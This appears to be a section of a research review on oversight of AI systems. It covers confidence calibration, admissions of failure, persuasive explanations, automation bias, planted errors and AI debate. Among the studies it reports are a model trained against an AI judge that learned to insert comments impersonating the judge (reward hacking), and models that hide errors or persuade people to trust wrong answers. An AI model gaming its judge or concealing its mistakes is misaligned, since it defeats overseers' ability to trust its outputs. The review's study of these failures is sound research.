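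*LoVeC* (2025) used preference training to make a model's stated confidence more accurate. A stronger model checked the facts and labeled the preference pairs, and the trained model became less overconfident. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that, of three training methods, reinforcement learning made confidence most useful for picking out reliable answers once the reasoning was complete. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that stated confidence stayed bunched at a few values even when the reward penalized miscalibration. Supervised training on varied confidence targets beforehand improved both calibration and how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

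Rewarding a model for calibrated confidence requires knowing which answers are right. A common choice is the Brier score, which penalizes a stated confidence $c$ by $(c - y)^2$, where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The expected penalty is lowest when $c$ equals the probability that the answer is right, so the score rewards honest reporting. If a developer used the judge's verdict as $y$, however, the penalty would be lowest when $c$ equals the probability of *approval*. In the earlier worked example, where the judge approved correct outputs and hidden errors equally often, a model trained this way would state 90% for both. It would state low confidence only for visible errors, which the judge could have caught without help.

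### Do models still admit failure?

A model states its confidence most bluntly when it admits that its answer is wrong. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model keeps making such admissions after reinforcement learning that neither rewards nor forbids them. In their main task, the model must combine four numbers into an arithmetic expression that reaches a target. They first trained the model on examples to report its failures, then trained it for 300 steps with a reward only for solving the problem.

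Feng and colleagues repeated this 20 times with a small Qwen model. The share of problems solved stayed between 34% and 49%, but the share of failures that the model admitted ranged from 26% to 90%. The average admission rate fell only slightly, from 68% before training to 63% after, with ten runs above the starting level and ten below. So chance determined whether the model became more or less likely to admit failure, and the training did not teach it concealment.

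Chance had a large effect on the admission rate. The researchers kept the random seed and the data fixed and changed only how the computer split up each batch of examples, which would make no difference in exact arithmetic but slightly changes the rounding errors. Across six such splits, the admission rate ranged from 19% to 85%.

For a judge, the difference is large. Suppose two models each solve 40% of their problems and never report failure after a success. The first admits 90% of its failures, so an answer without an admission is right about 87% of the time. The second admits 26%, so such an answer is right about 47% of the time. A user who had learned to trust the first model's answers when it admitted no failure would trust the second model's far too much, and the models' benchmark scores would not show this difference.

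A control experiment by Feng and colleagues suggests the cause. They taught the model to say "Thanks for the question" without any rule about when to say it, and after training the phrase appeared in 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the run. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to say it, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. Training reliably preserves a behavior if something specifies when it should occur, but the reward for solving problems doesn't specify when the model should admit failure.

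Penalizing the model for drifting from its starting behavior on failed answers was a partial remedy. It halved the spread between runs, though the model solved slightly fewer problems. In a larger, 7-billion-parameter model, it also cut false claims of success from 27% of failures to 14%. Directly rewarding admissions of failure can also work, but only if the model still makes some, because training can't reinforce behavior that never appears.

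These experiments rewarded checked success, not human approval. The main models were small, and the researchers did not find the same wide spread when they tested the Gemma and Phi families. Compared with this reward, training on human approval might encourage admissions more, if raters appreciate candor, or less, if they mark down a model for admitting that its answer is useless. The evidence on hedging suggests it would encourage them less.

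### What happens when explanations are written to persuade

An explanation carries more information than a percentage, and a model can shape it in more ways. In *When AI Persuades*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026) tested how well a persuasive explanation preserves people's trust in a wrong answer. Their 205 participants each saw 40 multiple-choice questions with an AI's answer and a short explanation, and 30 of the answers were wrong. For each question, participants rated their trust in the answer from 1 to 7 and said what that trust was based on.

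A Llama model wrote the explanations to order. Its instructions were to persuade users that the given answer was correct, and not to verify it. Fan and colleagues varied the explanations along four dimensions:

- The reasoning could, for example, go step by step, draw an analogy or describe what would have changed the answer.
- The evidence could be citations and statistics, equations, or nothing beyond the model's own say-so.
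- The tone could be neutral, flattering or sympathetic.
- The format could be plain text or include visual emphasis.

The paper's main claim is that people trusted wrong answers with persuasive explanations almost as much as right ones. This holds for the roughly 65% of ratings that participants said they had based on the explanation. Across all ratings, trust was 0.37 points higher for right answers. People who relied on what they already knew were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

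| Average trust, from 1 to 7 | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Relied on the explanation | 4.53 | 4.59 |
| Relied on their own knowledge | 4.47 | 5.76 |
| Easy questions | 3.69 | 4.98 |
| Biology, medicine and health | 5.10 | 4.76 |
| Business and management | 5.07 | 4.56 |
| Mathematics and logic | 3.95 | 4.98 |
| Politics and history | 3.71 | 5.00 |

In medicine, business, and hard questions generally, people trusted the wrong answers more than the right ones. One possible reason is that a right answer to a hard question may be complicated to justify, while a persuader can choose whatever sounds best. Citations and statistics were the most consistently persuasive evidence, and a neutral tone was more persuasive than flattery or sympathy. The most effective wrong explanations looked like ordinary expert writing, so watching for a sales pitch would not help a judge spot them.

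Participants aged 18 to 24 rated right answers only 0.14 points above wrong ones, while the gap in most older groups was around half a point or more. The gap was also small among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, at 0.19 points, compared with 0.56 for those with a bachelor's degree. Many participants came from a university, so the two groups with small gaps may largely overlap. People with high initial trust in AI were among the best in the study at telling right answers from wrong ones, rating right answers 5.78 and wrong ones 4.61, a gap of 1.17. Fan and colleagues also count this group among the most vulnerable, because its ratings of wrong answers were relatively high.

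Trust declined slightly over the 40 questions, from about 4.9 to 4.5. The correctness of one answer had no measurable effect on trust in the next. After ten low ratings in a row, average trust in the next answer was about 2, and after ten high ratings it was above 5.8. Fan and colleagues interpret this as trust eroding and recovering, but they counted any rating of 3 or below as a detected attack. Part of the pattern must come from some raters being consistently harsher than others.

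The study measures what judges will accept but not what approval training produces, because the misleading explanations came from an instruction to persuade. Fan and colleagues also say in one place that the explanations for right answers had no special style and in another that they used the same templates, which makes the comparison hard to interpret precisely. Still, approval training can reward a persuasive style as long as judges respond to style and the model varies its style, and the experiment is good evidence that judges do respond to it.

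### Choosing among many explanations

A persuader has this much freedom because a decision rarely has just one explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) makes this argument about a bank that must explain why its software refused a loan. The bank wants an explanation the applicant can't contest, while the applicant wants one that exposes any unfairness.

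Common explanation methods either score how much each input, such as income or postcode, contributed to a decision, or find a small change to the inputs that would have reversed it. Bordt and colleagues show that neither gives a unique answer for a complicated model. The result depends on the method, its settings, the exact model and the comparison data, and each choice is defensible. On a standard credit dataset, they found more than 100 different changes that would have reversed the decision for a single applicant. On a medical dataset, the explanations for two models that agreed on 94% of cases could differ even where the models agreed. In another test, the explanations for a 96% accurate cancer classifier were hard to distinguish from those for the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

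A bank can therefore pick the explanation that suits it without saying anything false. No examiner can prove the choice wrong, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner with access to the system should ignore its explanations and test its decisions directly.

They treat a company that builds diagnostic software with doctors as a cooperative case, where such explanations can be useful because everyone wants the same thing. Approval training blurs that division because, even with a shared goal, it favors whichever explanations the doctors find convincing.

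Bordt and colleagues studied tables of data. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) gives more direct evidence about language models that write their own reasons. The researchers put the solution in the prompt, which the model was not supposed to use. The model performed better, so it was using the solution, but its written reasoning seldom mentioned it. The gap between what the model used and what it wrote grew when the researchers used a reward model to guide the output.

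### Explanations that a judge can check

One defense of explanations is that they only have to make the answer easier to check, not reveal how the model works. This is a good defense, and much of Bordt and colleagues' argument doesn't apply to it. A judge who wants to know whether an answer is *right* doesn't need to know whether the stated reason is the one that led the model to it. For example, a quotation can settle the question even if the model found it after reaching its answer.

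In the earlier reading task, the judge has too little time to read the whole passage. One explanation is that the character leaves because she has lost faith in the mission, as her growing silence suggests. This is plausible, but the judge would have to read most of the passage to test it. The other explanation is a sentence in quotation marks with a paragraph number, so the judge can find the paragraph in seconds and read the surrounding text.

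Suppose an AI gives a rationale and a supporting quotation with each answer, and 70% of its answers are right. The judge finds the rationale convincing for 90% of right answers and 85% of wrong ones. When the judge looks up the quotation, it checks out for 90% of right answers but only 30% of wrong ones, because a quotation supporting a wrong answer usually has to be invented or irrelevant. Judges who don't look up the quotation approve 90% of all answers.

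| What the judge does | Wrong answers approved | Approved answers that are right |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the rationale | 85% | 71% |
| Looks up every quotation | 30% | 88% |
| Looks up one quotation in five | 78% | 73% |

The advantage comes from text the model didn't write, and it mostly disappears if the judge doesn't look at that text. This is a real danger because the kind of explanation that is easiest to check is also among the most persuasive when nobody checks it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, an invented quotation persuaded one of the judges even though they had the passage in front of them. Fan and colleagues' participants found citations the most convincing evidence.

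Their results by subject fit the idea that people judge answers better when they can check them. People separated right from wrong answers far better in mathematics and logic, where a reader can follow the steps, than in medicine, where most readers have to take the facts on trust. But they also did well in politics and history, so prior knowledge probably explains part of the difference.

Fan and colleagues propose software that would search for every citation and figure in an explanation and label each one verified or unverifiable. It could also block explanations that fail this check. They haven't tested the proposal, but it would at least remove the dependence on a hurried judge's diligence, and it should work well against fabricated sources like those Naboulsi counted.

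It would work less well against genuine but misleading quotations. If developers also used the labels as a reward, training would remove wrong answers with invented quotations and leave those with real sentences taken out of context. Error rates would still fall a lot at first. In the example, selecting once on whether the quotation passes would cut the error rate from 30% to 12.5%, while selecting on the rationale would cut it only to about 29%. To catch the remaining errors, a judge would have to read the paragraphs around the quotation and decide whether what the author meant supports the answer.

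## Do experience, warnings and slower thinking still protect the judge?

A quotation that can be looked up protects the judge only if the judge checks it. Human-automation researchers have therefore tried to change how people behave as well as what the machine shows them. They advise letting users learn the error rate from feedback, warning them that the system makes mistakes, making them think before they see its answer, and planting known errors to keep them alert.

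The main experiments on this advice used either machines whose errors the researchers had chosen or ready-made language models. None of these systems was trained to win the approval of the people who then judged it. The experiments can show whether a method helps with ordinary errors, but we can only infer whether it would still help after approval training from how the method works.

### Experience and feedback

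*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on complacency and on *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and disregard evidence against it. Experts and beginners showed both. Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. They trace both problems largely to attention.

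The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues involved both experience of the job and experience of the machine. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the program's first ten suggestions were always right, to establish its credibility with the 27 radiologists. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. On those 12, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, a much bigger drop than among the very experienced. So experience of reading mammograms helped, presumably because it made wrong suggestions easier to recognize. Experience of the program, which began with ten correct suggestions, may well have made accuracy worse, though no group skipped those ten cases for comparison.

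Users of a model whose remaining errors are mostly hidden see a run of apparent successes, so they will trust it too much if they count only the errors they catch. A trainer can correct this by revealing the right answer every time, including when the user has approved a wrong one. Users then learn the true error rate and can judge whether the model is worth using at all, but they still can't tell which answers to reject. If a model is right 87.5% of the time and its errors look just like its correct answers, a user who knows that figure can do no better than accept every answer.

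Feedback helps people catch errors only if it teaches them what the errors look like or where they occur. An expert can do this by explaining each hidden error, so that users learn to spot some of them. But if developers then train the model on these users' verdicts, training will remove the errors they learned to spot and leave the others.

### Warnings and training courses

The easiest safeguard to add is an on-screen warning. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested one on 186 fourth-year medical students. For each of three cases written to fit two diagnoses, students chose one diagnosis, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half of the students also saw a prominent notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the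 time with the notice and 15.3% without it.

Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students already trusted ChatGPT so little that a warning couldn't lower their trust much further. The students gave its advice about half the weight that people gave to advice in earlier experiments. The result is also imprecise, since the warning could have halved the odds of a change or more than doubled them. Because the cases were deliberately ambiguous, the experiment measured how much the students deferred to ChatGPT rather than how well they could catch its mistakes.

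A warning can lower people's trust in AI without helping them spot its errors. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a study in which warning people about AI as a source reduced their general trust in it, but not the influence of specific false content on their reasoning.

When errors are hidden, a general warning can make a judge reject more answers without making the approved ones more accurate. Suppose a model is wrong 12.5% of the time and a judge approves 90% of its answers, right or wrong. After a warning, the judge is more cautious and approves 80% of each. In every 100 answers, the extra caution stops 1.25 errors and rejects 8.75 correct answers, or seven for each error. The approved answers are still wrong 12.5% of the time. A more specific warning, for example that a model invents legal citations, is more useful because it prompts the judge to check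 something the model didn't write.

Longer training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which physicians diagnosed six fictitious patients and could choose to consult GPT-4o. All 44 had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For one group, the researchers inserted clinically significant errors into the model's suggestions. Physicians with error-free suggestions scored 84.9% on average, and those with errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, according to Patel, who writes the medical newsletter *AI-Rx*.

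Every physician took the course, so the trial can't show how much the course helped, only that it didn't solve the problem. The trial's registration, Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes the inserted errors as subtle but identifiable by trained doctors, so these physicians missed errors they should have had the knowledge to catch. A course that made them more attentive could in principle fix that, but it would do little about errors beyond their knowledge.

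### Thinking before seeing the answer

A *cognitive forcing function* is a feature that makes people think at the moment they decide, for example by hiding the machine's advice until they ask for it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) compared three such features with ordinary advice and with no advice.

Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a similar-tasting replacement with fewer carbohydrates. A simulated AI offered suggestions and was right about the ingredient 75% of the time. The researchers recruited 260 people online and analyzed results from 199, after excluding those who kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate and those who saw only designs that the paper doesn't cover.

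In the ordinary versions, the suggestion and an explanation appeared at once, sometimes with a statement of the AI's confidence. The forcing versions worked as follows:

- **On demand:** participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their mind.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message for 30 seconds saying that the AI was processing the image.

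The three forcing versions did not differ significantly from one another, so the results below combine them.

| | No AI | Ordinary advice | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of people who found the right ingredient despite wrong advice. It didn't improve results overall, which implies that people who thought for themselves also rejected some good advice. The AI was wrong on three of every twelve questions analyzed, so the figures imply that accuracy on the other nine fell from about 72% to 67%.

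Every time the AI made a mistake, it failed to recognize the starchiest item on the plate and suggested replacing the next starchiest, which was low in carbohydrates. Anyone who looked at the photograph had a fair chance of noticing the missed rice or bread, and about half the people without AI did.

Forcing works by restoring the judgment people would have made on their own, so its benefit depends on how good that judgment is. In this experiment, wrong advice cut accuracy from 49% to 8%, and forcing recovered 19 of the 41 points lost. If people working alone had found the right ingredient only 12% of the time on those questions, recovering the same share of the loss would have raised accuracy by less than two points.

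So it matters why an error is hidden. In Wen and colleagues' reading experiment, judges who read the passage and committed to an answer before seeing the argument might have resisted its invented quotations, because the argument couldn't have influenced that first answer. But a judge who lacks the knowledge to recognize an error can only guess when made to commit first.

The benefits were also uneven. Buçinca and colleagues split participants into halves by how much they enjoy mental effort. Only the half who enjoy it more improved significantly at choosing both the ingredient and the best replacement after wrong advice, from 2% to 11%. Both halves improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient alone. *When are cognitive forcing functions interesting* (2022), a post on a statistics blog at Columbia University, warns that an air of "small nudge, big effect" around such findings can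 hide differences in people's reasons.

People also tend to dislike being slowed down. They did best against wrong advice with the versions they trusted and liked least, although the average difference in liking was small (3.62 out of 5 for forcing and 3.78 for ordinary advice). Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* quotes a view that professionals in medicine or law may put up with the extra effort, while users of consumer applications typically abandon systems that demand it. A company that chose its interface by user ratings would probably remove the forcing function, much as approval training removes hedges that raters dislike.

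### When the judge has little knowledge of their own

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested people on two-option questions they could hardly answer alone. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language with a strict grammar. The researchers told participants that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and chose questions on which it was right exactly 75% of the time. Anyone who always agreed with it would score 75%.

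In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each. They first gave their own answer as a probability, then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and answered again. They had instructions on how to cross-examine it but no internet access. Before the conversation, half also read two arguments by the model, one for each answer.

Participants started at 55% accuracy, barely better than guessing, and reached 71% after questioning the model. This was significantly below the model's 75%, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. They showed some discernment, moving towards the model's answer less when it was wrong. Offering some of them a £6 bonus for effective questioning made no significant difference.

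Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong, perhaps because they had seen it argue for both sides and knew that at least one argument had to be flawed. But the researchers had not planned that comparison, and the arguments did not significantly improve accuracy overall. Participants who read them also gave less accurate probabilities, probably because they were more doubtful of a model that was usually right.

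In the study, participants reached the right answer on 72 of the 192 questions that the model had answered wrongly beforehand. In 20 of those 72 conversations, the model switched to supporting the right answer. In another 12, the participant either succeeded by accident, for example by entering the opposite of what they meant, or learned nothing useful from the conversation. In the other 40, the participant got the model to contradict itself or pieced together the right answer from its replies to different questions.

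Approval training would probably make looking for contradictions a weaker defense, since it made Wen and colleagues' reading model contradict itself less. Recchia and colleagues similarly note that this check won't expose a future model that is competently deceptive or consistently mistaken.

#### Twenty minutes of research

The second study gave people much more time and let them check the model's claims. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks and were paid at least $17.50 a question. For each question, they gave their initial view, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and gave their view again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without any other AI, before giving a final answer. Half also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research.

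People with the guide were right 73% of the time, and people without it 74%. Both groups again did about as well as they would have by always agreeing with the model. The guide may have distracted people, since experts thought only about 40% of its questions were likely to help a non-expert.

On average, doing research made people more confident in the model's answer even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, people's tendency to look for and favor evidence that supports what they already believe. A long answer contains many true statements, and someone who confirms a few of them may become more confident in the conclusion even though the mistake is elsewhere.

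Another possible explanation is that the model got some questions wrong because the easiest material to find supports the wrong answer, in which case research would have misled an unbiased person too. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to track the confidence of people who researched the same questions without seeing the model's answer.

Ten people worked without any AI, and their average accuracy was also 73%. Their scores varied far more than those of the 106 people who saw the model's answers, nearly all of whom scored close to 75%. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the answers, and two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to establish much, but we would expect this pattern if seeing the model's answers pulled both good and bad researchers towards the model's own accuracy.

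Everyone in both studies had to commit to an answer first, as in Buçinca and colleagues' "update" version. Neither study had a comparison group that skipped this step, so they don't measure its effect. They do show that committing first isn't enough to protect the judge when the first answer is little better than chance.

#### How a team can beat the model without catching its errors

These results are less encouraging than those of an influential earlier experiment. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than the model alone or people without it. The researchers thought that participants' cross-examination of the model had contributed.

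Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the transcripts and found little sign that sending more messages helped participants answer factual questions correctly. Participants whose final answer was right had sent an average of 4.5 messages, while those whose final answer was wrong had sent 5.6. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. On questions about a long passage of text, the number of messages made no difference.

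The suggested explanation is that people answered the factual questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. The message counts don't prove this, since people presumably send more messages about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong. But this strategy would be enough to produce the original result.

For example, suppose a judge faces 100 questions with four options each. The judge knows the answers to 40 and guesses the other 60, for a score of 55. The model is right on 70% of the questions, whether or not the judge knows the answer. If the judge answers the 40 and copies the model on the 60, the score is 40 + 42 = 82. The team beats both the judge and the model alone, even though the judge caught none of the model's errors on the 60 questions they didn't know.

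If approval training removes every error that this judge can recognize, the model gets all 40 questions that the judge knows right and still gets 42 of the others, so it scores 82 on its own. The team still scores 82, so the judge now adds nothing, and all 18 remaining errors are hidden from the judge. Recchia and colleagues expect the human advantage to shrink as models learn more facts. Training on the judge's verdicts could shrink it faster, because it targets the errors that the judge knows how to correct.

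### Planted errors

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real luggage so that screeners see threats more often and supervisors can measure how many the screeners catch. The 1993 complacency experiment gives some support for this practice, because people monitored the automated routine better when its reliability varied.

Managers could mix answers they know are wrong into the model's answers that judges check. This would expose a judge who approves everything without reading it, and it might keep the others attentive. But it is risky to use the share of these planted errors that judges catch to estimate how many real errors get through.

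In a hypothetical test, a manager mixes 50 planted errors into 800 real answers. The judge catches 45 of the planted errors, or 90%, and 10 real ones. If the real errors were as easy to spot as the planted ones, there would be about 11 of them, and the judge would have missed about one. But if training has removed the visible errors and left hidden ones in 12.5% of the answers, as in the earlier example, there are 100 real errors and the judge has missed 90.

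The estimate fails because a high catch rate shows only that the judge notices errors like the planted ones. People can plant only errors they have thought of, and they are likely to choose ones that a competent judge should notice, as the researchers in the physician trial did. The readers in Wen and colleagues' study, who kept up their effort with the trained model, might have scored very well on planted errors and still approved the model's hidden errors.

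It is better to take planted errors from the model's own answers, because this tests judges on errors the model actually makes. If experts find wrong answers that judges approved, a manager can show those answers to other judges and measure how many they approve. The manager needs to replace the collection regularly, because another round of training can change which errors are common.

### Slow expert review of a sample

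To find such errors, somebody has to check answers more thoroughly than the ordinary judge can. Checking every answer this way would be too expensive, but an organization can give experts a random sample of the answers its judges approved, with plenty of time and access to the original sources. The sample has to be random because experts who review only the answers somebody questioned will never see the errors that nobody noticed.

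Unlike planted errors, a random sample of approved answers measures their real error rate, and nobody has to guess what the errors will look like. Even a small sample is informative when errors are common. If experts check 100 approved answers and find 12 errors, the true rate is probably between 7% and 20%. With 400 answers and 50 errors, the range narrows to about 10% to 16%. Either result would alert a manager who had concluded from planted errors that almost nothing was getting through.

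Sampling real conversations can also reveal behavior that a model shows only to some people, like the manipulation of susceptible users that Williams, Carroll and colleagues found. If 2% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 100 conversations has an 87% chance of including at least one with a susceptible user.

Sampling is much less effective at catching rare, disastrous errors. Experts would have to review about 3,000 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing even one error of a kind that occurs once in 1,000 answers. Sampling also doesn't help someone who has already acted on a wrong answer outside the sample, though it can show which subjects need a full check in future.

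The result also depends on how many errors the experts catch. If they recognize eight errors in ten, a true error rate of 12.5% will look like 10%, which is still a useful warning. The larger risk is that the experts miss the same errors as the ordinary judges, perhaps because both rely on the same summary or have seen the model's answer before forming their own view. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers had time, money and the internet, and still grew more confident in wrong answers. Reviewers should therefore work out their own answer from the sources before they see the model's. This is a cognitive forcing function, and it has the best chance of working with people who know enough to answer alone.

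## Does an opponent, a critic or a panel help the judge?

When even experts can't answer a question alone, the judge has to decide based on what an adviser says. Another kind of design assumes that the adviser will argue to win, defending a wrong answer as readily as a right one, so it gives someone else a reason to expose the adviser's errors. Courts do much the same when they give a defendant a lawyer, because nobody expects the prosecutor to make the defendant's case.

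Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed training AI systems through debate in *AI safety via debate* (2018). They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. If so, a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument alone may still recognize it once an opponent points it out.

### How consultancy and debate work

In *consultancy*, one adviser argues over several rounds for an assigned answer, which may be wrong. The judge can question the adviser before choosing an answer. Consultancy stands in for ordinary RLHF, where a model earns its reward by convincing a judge and no opponent argues back.

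In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposing answers. They usually write at the same time, then read each other's arguments and respond in the next round. In some versions, the judge can also ask questions. The adviser whose answer the judge chooses wins, and the other loses.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) compared debate between two opposing advisers with consultancy by a lone adviser in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. The advisers were people who could read the short stories that the questions were about, while the judge saw only the passages they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. More skilled advisers made judges more accurate in debates and less accurate in consultancies. This is the main attraction of debate, because optimization pressure makes a lone adviser more dangerous but might make a pair of opponents more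 useful.

The judges' mistakes help explain the difference. In 52% of the consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates they got wrong, the honest debater could have made better use of the story, as a more skilled debater presumably would.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, replaced the human advisers with language models. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 versions of an argument and kept the best. Judges of debates became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Human judges still chose wrongly in 161 of 953 cases across debates and consultancies. In debates, this was usually because the debater with the right answer picked poor quotations. In consultancies, judges again struggled to extract the evidence.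 A judge who sees no evidence against the consultant's answer can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it.

In both experiments, the advisers could read a text that the judge could not, so an opponent could win by quoting the right sentence. Debate's advantage shrinks when the judge can read the text too, which suggests that some of the benefit came from giving the judge evidence rather than from exposing bad reasoning.

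### What happens when people judge AI debates

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) hid no text from their 507 human judges. The advisers' only advantage was knowing more about the topics, which were ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate or questioned a consultant, then chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the advisers, and debaters had three turns of up to 100 words each.

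| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

Consultancy made people more confident but not more accurate. Debate raised accuracy by a statistically significant 16 points, but part of that gain could reflect a low starting point. The researchers had arranged for about half the participants to start with a false general belief about the topic, and the debate group happened to start well below 50% accuracy. Random guessing would have raised its accuracy by nearly 9 points. The percentages fit groups of 92 people for debate and 80 for consultancy. With groups that small, the debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, or than the consultancy group's 48.8%.

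The researchers calculated the group votes afterwards from individual verdicts. Most of the improvement came from the debates. The individuals whose verdicts were used were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so a simple majority added about one point and weighting by confidence about four. Weighting helped because confident people were more often right, with 74% of verdicts correct when stated confidence was at least 75 out of 100. That benefit may not carry over to a model trained on approval. Wen and colleagues' readers became surer of their mistakes after the model was trained this way, and a weighted vote would give those mistakes extra weight. Discussing the debate in groups didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

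Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether rhetoric can affect the outcome of a debate. Their 369 participants each read one debate about a detective story. One AI debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, using the same pool of evidence. The researchers rewrote one side's arguments in one of four ways: making them longer, filling them with jargon, using logical fallacies, or exploiting *anchoring*, people's tendency to stick to the first information they receive. The rewritten side was right in some debates and wrong in others.

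On average, the rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The four techniques had similar estimated effects, from 7 to 11 points, but the experiment was too small to establish any one of these effects. Only 30% of participants correctly identified the side that had used the technique. Those who did were less likely to choose that side than those who did not (48% against 63%).

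Liu and colleagues had already screened the manipulated debates on six AI models. They kept a debate only if it shifted at least one model's verdict towards the manipulated side and shifted none the other way. Otherwise they generated it again. This is selection by approval on a very small scale, with AI models as the judges, and the rhetoric that passed also worked on people.

Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the right answer spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. This gap could mean that speaking order is a bigger problem than rhetoric, or that some of the mysteries were easier than others. There were only four mysteries, each with a fixed speaking order, so the comparison is between one pair of mysteries and the other.

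Debate can help people, as Carro and colleagues found, and still be open to manipulation, as Liu and colleagues found. Carro and colleagues compared people's views before and after a debate in which neither side had special instructions to manipulate. Liu and colleagues compared debates with one another after giving one side a rhetorical advantage. Suppose judges are right 58% of the time after an ordinary debate, and rhetoric shifts that figure by 8.6 points in favor of the side using it. If only the dishonest side uses it, judges are right about 49% of the time, and the debate hasn't helped them. If both sides use it, the effects might cancel out and judges might decide on the evidence, but Liu and colleagues didn't test that.

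Neither study trained its debaters. Carro and colleagues used a ready-made model, and Liu and colleagues told their debaters which techniques to use. Training pushes both debaters to find whatever wins, so researchers have to run the training to learn what that is.

### What training does to debaters

In an early study, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained models to win debates about stories that the judge could not see, and the judge became more accurate (*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*).

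*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more direct test at Google DeepMind. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge's verdict serves as the reward. The researchers chose competition mathematics because it has known answers, but they kept those answers out of debate training and used them only for measurement.

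In each round of training, the model, acting as proposer, writes a solution. The same model, acting as critic under different instructions, argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker model that never changes reads both and judges eight times whether the final answer is right. If it accepts the answer six times, the proposer's reward is 0.75 and the critic's is 0.25. For comparison, the researchers also trained a proposer with no critic.

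Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth using the *Matthews correlation coefficient*, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for verdicts no better than chance, and found that it dropped steadily. The proposer learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial, although nobody had altered the judge. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports a similar failure with AI judges that have no reference answer to compare with.

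With a critic, the judge's agreement with the truth held up for much longer, and accuracy leveled off instead of collapsing.

| Source of the reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| AI judge alone | 72.6% |
| AI judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Answer key | 77.3% |

The critic recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 percentage points between the judge alone and the answer key, or 45%. Accuracy also stayed near its peak, which is more useful because most real tasks have no answer key, so a developer can't see the peak and stop there.

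Some of that stability may come from slower training. To keep the two-sided training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only about half of each batch to train the proposer's solutions. This put the proposer under less optimization pressure at any given step, so a proposer trained alone but equally slowly might also have taken longer to exploit the judge. The paper doesn't report that comparison.

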